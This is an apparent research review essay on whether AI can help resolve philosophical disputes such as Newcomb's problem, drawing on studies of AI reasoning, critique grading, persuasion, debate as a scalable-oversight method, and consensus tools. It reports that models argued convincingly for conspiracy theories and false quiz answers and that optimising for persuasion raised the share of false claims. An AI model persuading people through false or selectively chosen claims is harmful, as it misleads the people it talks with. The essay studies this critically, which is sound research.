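None of the 21 professional philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (Ye, Moore and colleagues, 2024) was convinced that language models could reliably help with serious philosophical thinking. The philosophers came from 14 American departments, and each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Those who had hardly used language models tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic they chose. Some thought that models could help teach undergraduates or introduce someone to a topic, but individual philosophers called the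 models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly".

The philosophers found the models too neutral, commenting on ideas in the abstract without committing to a view. They also found them passive and incurious, which is a problem for someone who does not yet know what she wants to say. Many of the philosophers got their ideas from reading and from talking to colleagues, and they valued colleagues who listened charitably but were also willing to push an idea further. Ye and colleagues concluded that models lacked both a sense of self, including memory and consistent beliefs, and the initiative needed for a good conversation.

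These interviews measured how useful models were to experts, and a model that is a dull partner may still reason well. Some of the dullness probably came from companies training their models not to take sides. The models in the 2026 survey were more willing to take a position, at least when asked to choose.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, reported a much larger benefit in a February interview with Wiblin (2026). He said that ChatGPT Pro had helped him enormously with formal philosophy and had let him work out mathematical parts of a new theory that would have been beyond his training. The theory, a position in population ethics that he calls the saturation view, holds that variety is valuable in itself, so additional copies of the same type of life add less and less value.

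In a toy version with invented figures, the first life of a given type counts in full and each further copy counts half as much as the one before. However many identical lives worth 1 there are, their total value stays below 2 (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), so they can never outweigh a single life worth 100. This blocks the Repugnant Conclusion when the barely worthwhile lives are all alike.

Anyone with the right training can check such a sum, so a model's help with it is fairly easy to trust. But a correct sum doesn't establish that the thousandth happy life matters less than the first, which many philosophers would dispute. MacAskill's report is also one user's testimony, and it doesn't compare the model's help with a mathematician's.

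A harder test is whether specialists accept a model's own arguments. *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal, published the largely AI-written article that Simon Goldstein submitted. This is better evidence of an argument's quality than ratings from the public. But journals publish both sides of philosophical stalemates, so publication doesn't show that an argument is sound. It is also hard to tell how much of the thinking in a joint work came from the model.

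The dataset by Cooper and colleagues also provides some evidence about shorter objections. Models wrote about half of its critiques (478 of 951). The researchers included some that their best AI graders had rated highly, and human experts agreed with some of those ratings. More often, the models' critiques were weak. Models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, then added an explanation that showed they had not understood it. The researchers deliberately looked for critiques that were difficult to grade, so the dataset does not show how good a typical critique is.

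### Reasoning about moral cases

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar is much more favourable to recent models, which he thinks are probably better at moral reasoning than the average person. His research group asks whether a response is *reasonable*, meaning well argued and within a socially acceptable range, without assuming that moral dilemmas have objectively right answers.

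In an early study from April 2025, the group gave models and people twelve short moral cases and asked them to identify the morally relevant features, say what reasons those features gave, combine the reasons into an argument and reach a conclusion. Judges who did not know the source of each response rated the models' responses at least as highly as the humans'. When the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases, the models' ratings tended to fall relative to the humans'.

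Lazar came to distrust such judgements because length and style sway them. His group therefore generated more than 4,000 new cases and kept 1,000. They compared the features a model identified in a plain case with those it identified when the same case contained distractions. The lists largely matched. Lazar acknowledges that the test may be too easy, although one very small model failed it. A model could also pass by making the same mistake in both versions.

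Another test, MoReBench, comes closer to measuring the quality of reasoning. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each of 1,000 cases and weighted them by importance. For example, if noticing a promise were worth three points, considering a bystander two and suggesting a compromise one, an analysis that overlooked only the bystander would score four out of six, or 67%. The best models scored around 60–70% on the real lists.

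Lazar doubted that this was a poor result, because nobody knew how a human would have scored. The philosophers had listed what a good analysis should contain, whereas the models had been asked to write one. He and Menghang Zhu therefore gave models the philosophers' task, and the best score rose to 89%. They also found that the models' lists contained fewer ambiguous criteria than the philosophers' lists. When they removed the ambiguities from the philosophers' lists, the models' original scores improved significantly.

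Lazar concludes from this that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable". The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim, that the models can identify the considerations philosophers would want an analysis to cover. This is part of good reasoning, and no model could do it a few years ago. In a stalemate, however, both sides can usually list the same considerations and still disagree about how much each one matters. OpenAI, among others, has funded Lazar's work, though he sharply criticizes how its models treat unjust rules.

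### Skill and opinion in Newcomb-like problems

In decision theory, researchers can test a model's skill separately from its opinions, as Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues did in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Their dataset covers Newcomb's problem and similar choices, such as those in which an agent deals with another agent that reasons the same way.

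Some of the questions test capability and have an answer that nobody in the field disputes. For example, someone might ask what evidential decision theory recommends if the predictor is right only half the time. One box is then worth $500,000 (0.5 × $1,000,000) and two are worth $501,000 (0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,001,000), so even evidential decision theory recommends taking both. A committed causal decision theorist would agree that it does. Other questions test attitude by asking what one should do in cases where experts disagree.

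Attitudes varied widely between models, but each model's attitude was fairly consistent across kinds of question, which suggests that the models were doing more than reciting a familiar answer to Newcomb's problem. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box.

A one-boxer might take this as a sign that understanding the subject leads to the right answer. Among people, though, understanding seems to go with two-boxing, since 73% of decision theorists, who presumably understand these problems best, favour two boxes. Understanding can't be leading both groups to the truth, so whichever answer is right, something else must explain why the models or the specialists favour the wrong one.

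The link could come from the training data, without any insight. A model that learned a lot from online rationalists' discussions of such problems would get better at calculating what each theory recommends, and might also pick up their preference for taking one box.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by training two copies of one model on explanations of both theories, using texts by one-boxers for one copy and texts by two-boxers for the other. If both copies became more skilled and moved towards evidential decision theory, the writers' opinions would be a poor explanation of the original link. If each copy adopted the view of the writers it was trained on, the link would probably be better evidence of who writes about decision theory than of which theory is right.

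### Whose marks count

People who grade philosophy have philosophical views of their own. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early example of the difficulty this creates, a system called MedEthEx that was meant to give doctors ethical guidance. A medical ethicist trained it by judging how a doctor should respond in various cases, such as when a patient refuses treatment. The system needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed and could at best predict what its own trainer would say.

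Cooper and colleagues tried to avoid this by having people rate critiques rather than conclusions. The main ratings are *centrality*, which is how much it would damage a text if the claims under attack were false, and *strength*, which is how far the critique refutes those claims. Suppose a text gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, either of which would be enough, and each has a 50% chance of being correct. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason lowers this by a third, to 50%, so that reason's centrality is one third.

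Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the text's case that the critique destroys. Raters also score the critique's correctness, clarity, focus on a single issue and amount of irrelevant material, then give an overall mark. They may not give credit for appeals to authority, such as "Most philosophers reject dualism" as a critique of dualism, so the marks at least don't reward following the majority.

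To compare two graders, the researchers take a weighted average of the gaps between their marks:

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × irrelevant material + 0.05 × single issue.

(If the human finds a critique too unclear to assess, only the overall and clarity marks count.) For example, when Claude Opus 4 made its mistake about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, its marks differed from Cooper's by 0.9 overall, 0.9 on centrality times strength, and 1 on correctness, so its distance from her was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Most differences are far smaller.

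| Second human rater | Critiques that both people rated | Second rater's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

In 2025, then, a colleague was a better guide to Cooper's marks than the best model, though not by a huge margin. People also make mistakes unrelated to philosophical disagreement. On the 52 critiques the group discussed, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the group's final average. After she rechecked them alone, with AI ratings available for comparison, the gap fell to 0.077. She thought most of the improvement came from rechecking and little from the AI ratings.

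The choice of scoring rule also matters. By squared error, only a few of the most advanced models predicted the overall marks better than someone who gave every critique the average mark. But squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a model can do worse than that baseline and still tell good critiques from bad ones. Suppose half of a set of critiques deserve 1 and half deserve 0. A grader that always gives 1 or 0 and is right 70% of the time has an average squared error of 0.30. Someone who can't tell the critiques apart and gives them all 0.5 has an error of 0.25.

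Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a model's score on this dataset largely measures agreement with one careful person. Other researchers have begun to rely on such scores. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses a version of the dataset with 763 human-written critiques to check whether further training changes how well a model judges arguments. This use is reasonable because it compares a model with its own earlier version. Training models to match her ratings would be riskier, because they would learn Cooper's philosophical leanings along with her standards.

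Most of the raters' disagreements were about what a text meant, and discussion often resolved those. Others were about how much a critic may take for granted. For example, one text argues that choosing to have a deaf child through IVF is morally like deafening a newborn. A critique replies that the child chosen through IVF would otherwise not have existed, and that an act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off. Many people find that principle attractive at first, but it has well-known problems. A rater must decide whether to grade the critique by how convincing a newcomer would find it or by how well it would hold up after the next few replies.

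Raters sometimes disagree because their intuitions differ. According to one text, poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, a person born without legs is just as unfree to walk as one whose government removed their legs just after birth. Four raters gave the critique overall marks of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Readers who share its intuition will think it strong, and they tend to be the ones who already reject the text's conclusion.

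The researchers also admit that their method fails when a text depends entirely on a disputed claim, such as that one should take one box in Newcomb's problem, and the critique simply denies that claim. A rater then has to take a side to score the critique. The researchers met this problem less often than differences of interpretation, but they chose the texts, and it may be the normal case in a real stalemate.

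Publishing the marks from each side of a dispute separately would be more informative than averaging them. If two-boxers on Newcomb's problem give an essay 0.8 and one-boxers give it 0.2, the average of 0.5 makes it look mediocre, when two-boxers think it very good and one-boxers think it very bad. Separate marks would also reveal any argument for two-boxing that one-boxers rated highly, which would be a much better candidate for ending the dispute than one that only two-boxers admired.

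### What graders can score without taking a side

Judges can grade some qualities of an argument without deciding which side is right. Theorem provers can already check validity, for example, but philosophical stalemates are seldom about whether an argument is valid.

Fairness to opponents is more revealing, and the design of the Dennett experiment is a good way to test it. Researchers could collect defences of two-boxing by two-boxers, mix in some by a model, and ask other two-boxers to pick out the imitations. If they couldn't, that would be decent evidence that the model understands the position well enough to state it as its holders do, though poor evidence that its arguments are good. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a similar test of how well people understand rival political views.

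Researchers can also score consistency, which Lazar considers especially important because current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a question. His group wrote 100 sets of seven statements, with each statement in a set better than the last in one respect. A set might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. The researchers had models choose between each statement and various unrelated ones, 20 times for each pair, and reversed the order in half of the trials. If a model's preferences are coherent, better statements should win more often.

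The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, and a version of GLM 4.5 without its developer's final training scored 10%. With only 20 choices for each pair, chance may explain some of the failures. The test also concerns preferences, so it does not show how coherent a model's philosophical arguments are.

A version for decision theory could use the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because the copy will almost certainly do the same. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal, because one's choice has no effect on the copy's. If a model took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal decision theory recommends, and then cooperated with its copy for the evidential reason, its answers would seem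 inconsistent and need explaining, whichever theory is correct.

Graders can also count errors. They could insert a known mistake into a good essay and see whether a model finds it, deducting marks for false alarms so that a model gains nothing by objecting to everything. They could also look for mistakes in the model's own essays. Two-boxers agree with Gemini 1.5's choice, but they could mark down its false claim about what one-boxing assumes as readily as one-boxers could.

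## Whether argument with AI moves people towards the truth

An AI can earn high marks for an essay on Newcomb's problem without changing anyone's mind. To break a stalemate, its arguments have to change minds, and do so more often when their conclusions are true. Researchers use the term *truth advantage* for how much more often an AI persuades people of true conclusions than false ones. They can measure it by having an AI argue for the true answer with some people and a false one with others, then comparing the share of each group it convinces. If the shares are equal, being convinced is no evidence that the conclusion is true.

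The main experiments concern politics, conspiracy theories and quiz questions. Most participants were hearing the arguments for the first time, whereas philosophers in a stalemate have known the arguments in their dispute for years.

### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model by text for about nine minutes, and rated it again. Models shifted opinion most, by 10.6 points, when instructed to present plenty of facts and evidence. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could shifted it by 8.3 points.

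The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. About 81% were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of its August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
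| Choosing each reply by its predicted effect on the listener | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 points (possibly chance) | +4.9 points |

Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness is close to what the pessimists fear. The chatbot wrote at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, a second model predicted which would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. False claims became slightly more common, although nobody had told the chatbot to make them.

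Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A model pushed to produce many facts may run short of true ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with unusually persuasive people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. In three of the experiments, each conversation was about one of ten positions on UK policy. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, had picked the positions they expected to argue best. They did about eight hours of paid research and competed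 for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

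AI's lead seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Neither political study can show a truth advantage, because political opinions have no agreed right answers. But the 2026 study found that people were poor at noticing false claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims they had heard (a correlation of 0.05).

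AI's success would carry over to philosophy only if presenting many considerations could sway people who have already met most of them. That seems doubtful for Newcomb's problem, where both sides accept the same facts. AI's lead was also smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points compared with 7.0), and specialists in a stalemated debate know far more than any of them. Philosophers also have time to think of replies. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

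### Conspiracy theories

Experiments on conspiracy theories are a better test of whether argument with AI moves people towards the truth, because most of the theories are false. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the evidence each person gave. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

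*Just the Facts* (2026) examined which features of such conversations matter. Belief still fell by 11.6 points out of 100 when the model was not told to persuade and just supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. Neither warning people that the AI would try to persuade them nor halving the length of the conversation detectably weakened the effect. It weakened sharply only when the model could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. So the believers were responding to reasons, or at least to what looked like reasons.

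In both studies the AI argued for the conclusion that was almost certainly true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same method works for false conclusions. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it, with equal odds. They allowed the models to lie, except in one experiment where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments.

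| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

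When the models could lie, true claims had no consistent advantage over false ones in their effect on average belief. In the experiment with the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, people rated the case for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than the case against it. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 behaved very differently. It usually argued against the theory despite being told to argue for it, and belief fell by 14 points.

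Some other measures favoured the truth. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Hearing the case against a theory also made people much more willing to post against it, while hearing the case for it did little to make them promote it. When a model corrected its false claims straight afterwards, belief in the theory dropped below its starting level.

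The instruction to be accurate helped partly because it changed which side the model took. In about 15% of conversations, GPT-4o never really argued for the conspiracy theory and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. But even accurate claims could mislead when the model chose them selectively. In the experiments without the instruction, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points.

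A rule against false claims would do much less in a philosophical stalemate than it does against a conspiracy theory, which has few true facts to support it. In Newcomb's problem, an AI can truthfully tell one philosopher that people who take one box nearly always end up richer, and another that taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. The rule would favour the right answer only if the wrong side ran out of true things to say, and neither side has in more than fifty years. The participants in Costello and colleagues' later study also started out undecided, unlike committed one-boxers and two-boxers.

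### Questions with an answer key

Quiz questions allow an exact comparison between persuasion towards true and false conclusions. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues rewarded people for correct answers while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to steer them. People chose the right answer 89% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for that. With human persuaders, who were paid for succeeding, the figures were 85% and 35%.

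People would often have chosen the right answer without help, so the apparently huge advantage for truth here may not be real. If about 71% would have been right on their own, Claude moved roughly 17 people in every 100 in whichever direction it pushed, and truth had no advantage. Truth had an advantage only if that share was lower.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by looking at cases where the persuader disagreed with the participant. Their 30 questions covered physics, probability, logic and general facts. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. In their last experiment, each participant discussed a final question on which the persuader was equally likely to be right or wrong. The right-hand column below shows the earlier calculation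 for their results.

| Persuader | True answers convinced | False answers convinced | Chance that an answer is right if it convinced you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 55% |

Being convinced by a person was therefore stronger evidence of the truth than being convinced by GPT-5, even though GPT-5 convinced more people. The pessimists predict this, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference between the two truth advantages.

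Much of the human truth advantage came from people who had to argue against their own earlier answer. They convinced others 74% of the time when their assigned answer was true and 26% of the time when it was false. A person defending something she thinks is false may reveal that she doesn't believe it, or may not know enough to defend it well. A language model that can argue fluently for anything gives listeners fewer such signs.

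The AI's truth advantage was larger among more confident participants. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated it at about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Most of the increase came from people whose first answer was right. At 90% confidence, the AI persuaded about 60% of people with a correct answer to abandon it, compared with about 77% of those with an incorrect one.

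In the quiz, confidence protected people from persuasion more when they were right, presumably because many of them knew something that supported their answer. Philosophers in a stalemate also tend to be confident, but the same pattern would hold for them only if confident philosophers who are right have better grounds than confident philosophers who are wrong. If Smith is correct that people mostly keep the views they start with, a two-boxer and a one-boxer may resist equally well. People who enjoy effortful thinking were also harder to persuade in the quiz, and philosophers presumably enjoy it, which would make them harder to move in either direction.

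The role of feedback is more worrying. In the third experiment, an AI discussed four questions with each participant and was either right about all of them or wrong about all of them. It then argued against a correct answer that the participant felt sure of.

| What participants learned after each question | AI that had been right persuaded | AI that had been wrong persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
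| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

Participants who saw the correct answers learned to distrust the bad adviser, while those who didn't see them went on trusting it. Philosophers are like the second group, since nobody can tell them afterwards whether they should have taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Relying on an AI's track record is also risky. In the first row, the AI talked two thirds of people out of a correct belief after giving four good answers.

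Some false answers were too hard for the models to defend. One question asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day will be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded 54% of the time. Across the experiments, the models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer and in one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one.

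A concession like this is good evidence because a short calculation forces it. Frege conceded to Russell for a similar reason. On most of the other quiz questions, the models could keep defending a false answer throughout the conversation, as people can in a philosophical stalemate. Models may also be conceding less often as they get better at following instructions. GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations, but the researchers had removed some of the questions that caused the most concessions.

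### Debates before a judge

In the experiments so far, people heard an AI argue for only one side. AI safety researchers have proposed having two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who knows less than they do. Each debater can improve its chance of winning by pointing out the other's mistakes. If defending a falsehood is harder than exposing one, the judge should tend to choose the truth, even on questions the judge could not have answered alone.

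In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges who saw only the question and the possible answers. In this setting, making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer could find better quotations.

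Later in 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues reported in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this success depended on the hidden text. Debate did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information, as in mathematics and logic problems.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to two AI advisers on opposite sides or to a single adviser. Hearing both sides improved accuracy by about 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the topic. Sceptics of mainstream science also improved, but less than people who accepted it. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI models playing people with various backgrounds.

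All these studies measure success by how often the judge's verdict matches a known answer. Without a known answer, the researchers would know which debater had won but not whether the verdict was correct. The dispute over moral realism has no known answer, so we can conclude little from the exchange in which GPT-5 argued Claude Opus 4.1 out of moral anti-realism.

A debate about Newcomb's problem would resemble the mathematics problems more than the short stories, because the judge can read the whole problem and the debaters have no hidden passage to quote. Human experts have argued about the problem since 1969, and the rest of the profession, in effect their judge, is still divided. AI debaters would improve on this only if the losing side has a flaw that human opponents have missed and that judges would recognise once someone pointed it out. The contradiction in Gödel's premises shows that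 this is possible, but a debate that exposed no such flaw would tell us little.

### Agreement that nobody checks for truth

Some systems are designed to produce agreement directly. The best known is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the study. In small groups, each member wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the statement with the best predicted support, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

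Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards, but the experiment could not show whether they had moved closer to the truth. The system searches for wording that people will endorse, so if a group's members shared a mistaken belief, it would probably give them a clear and popular statement of that belief.

An AI system that drafts statements for both sides to endorse could write, about Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers usually leave richer and that taking the second box always adds $1,000 to whatever is in the first. Both sides would endorse this because they already believe it. They would endorse the same answer to the problem only if its wording were vague enough to cover both choices, and they would disagree again as soon as someone had to choose. Such statements are more useful when people need a policy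 they can all accept, since a fair compromise has value even if nobody knows which side is right.

Discussion among AI models can also produce agreement without any new reason for it. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of AI agents discuss a research topic and write a proposal. They repeated this 50 times for each of 20 topics, then estimated how many distinct ideas each set of proposals contained. The estimate would be about 1 for 50 near-copies and close to 50 for 50 unrelated proposals.

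| Roles of the agents | Different ideas | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers of equal rank | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| A mix of senior, mid-career and junior researchers | not compared here | 8.3 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.7 | 8.5 |

Assigning agents to different fields produced the least varied ideas of the arrangements tested. Groups in which a senior expert led the discussion also produced proposals that were very similar to one another. Increasing the group size from three agents to seven raised the number of different ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Groups settled on an idea sooner when more of their agents could talk to one another.

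Chen and colleagues trace the loss of variety in research proposals mainly to the way the agents interact. Many proposals on one topic can be good, but one-boxing and two-boxing can't both be right, so models that come to agree on a philosophical question could have found the right answer. If their discussion works in the same way as the agents', though, they would agree mainly because of how they interact, which has no connection with which answer is right. In that case, 50 panels of AI philosophers that all endorsed two-boxing would be much weaker evidence than 50 separate verdicts. Researchers who wanted to use such panels should record each model's answer before the discussion and ask any model that changes its answer which argument changed it.

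### An experiment for philosophy

In an experiment on a real stalemate, researchers would not know the correct answer. They could partly make up for this by planting errors in the arguments. Even without knowing whether one-boxing is right, they would know which mistakes they had put into an argument for it, so they could test whether philosophers respond to the quality of an argument or only to its polish.

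Suppose researchers recruited philosophers who had already taken a side on Newcomb's problem and asked each how confident she was. The philosophers would then discuss the problem with an AI, except for a comparison group that would discuss an unrelated subject. The researchers would randomly decide whether the AI argued for one box or for two and, separately, whether its argument contained a planted error. They would ask about everyone's confidence again right after the conversation and six months later.

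Both camps must be able to recognise the planted errors as errors once they see them. Gemini 1.5's claim that one-boxers must believe in backward causation would qualify, as would a miscalculated expected value or a conclusion that doesn't follow. A panel of one-boxers and two-boxers could check in advance that the planted errors meet this standard and that the other versions contain no such errors. The panel should also judge whether the AI made the best case for each side. Otherwise, one side might win only because the AI argued for it more skilfully.

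The number of participants matters because few philosophers are likely to change sides. If about one in ten did so in each of two groups of 100, a difference between the groups of less than about 8 percentage points could easily be chance:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 100) ≈ 0.083.

The 48 decision theorists who answered the PhilPapers Survey would be far too few. With 12 in each of the four groups, the difference would have to be about 24 points to be detectable. Changes in confidence would be easier to detect than changes of side, so the researchers should measure both.

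| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Flawed arguments persuade as well as sound-looking ones | Philosophers can't filter AI's mistakes, so agreement that AI produced would be almost worthless as evidence |
| Flawed arguments persuade less, but both sides do equally well | Philosophers catch plain errors, but the arguments that survive do not favour either side, and the stalemate stands |
| One side persuades more, only without the errors, and the change lasts | Some evidence for that side, since people gave up views they were attached to and kept to the change after time to reply |
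| People change their minds but have changed back six months later | The conversation made an impression that did not survive reflection, or old habits of thought returned |
| Hardly anyone moves | AI has little to add to a debate whose arguments everyone already knows |

The third result would be the most exciting and need the most care. The argument might depend on a false premise that nobody on the panel thought to question. Planted errors can't test for this, because researchers can plant only mistakes they already know how to recognise. The researchers should ask the people who changed their minds which premise they had given up, then show that premise to the best remaining defenders of the other side. If the defenders had a good reply, the researchers could repeat the experiment with the reply included and see whether the advantage remained.

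The delay also creates an ethical problem. Researchers who plant errors normally explain them at the end of the session, but correcting the philosophers then would spoil the measurement six months later, because such corrections more than reversed the effect in the conspiracy experiments. The philosophers would have to agree beforehand that some of them might hear a faulty argument and not learn about it until the study ended. That warning could make them more careful than usual, although warning people about persuasion did not detectably weaken its effect in *Just the Facts*.

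The researchers could first run a smaller version on the stopped clock, a Gettier case. AIs would argue for and against the view that knowledge is justified true belief, with philosophers on both sides. Most philosophers think Gettier refuted that view, so if the side arguing against it did no better than the other, we would learn very little from a tie on Newcomb's problem.
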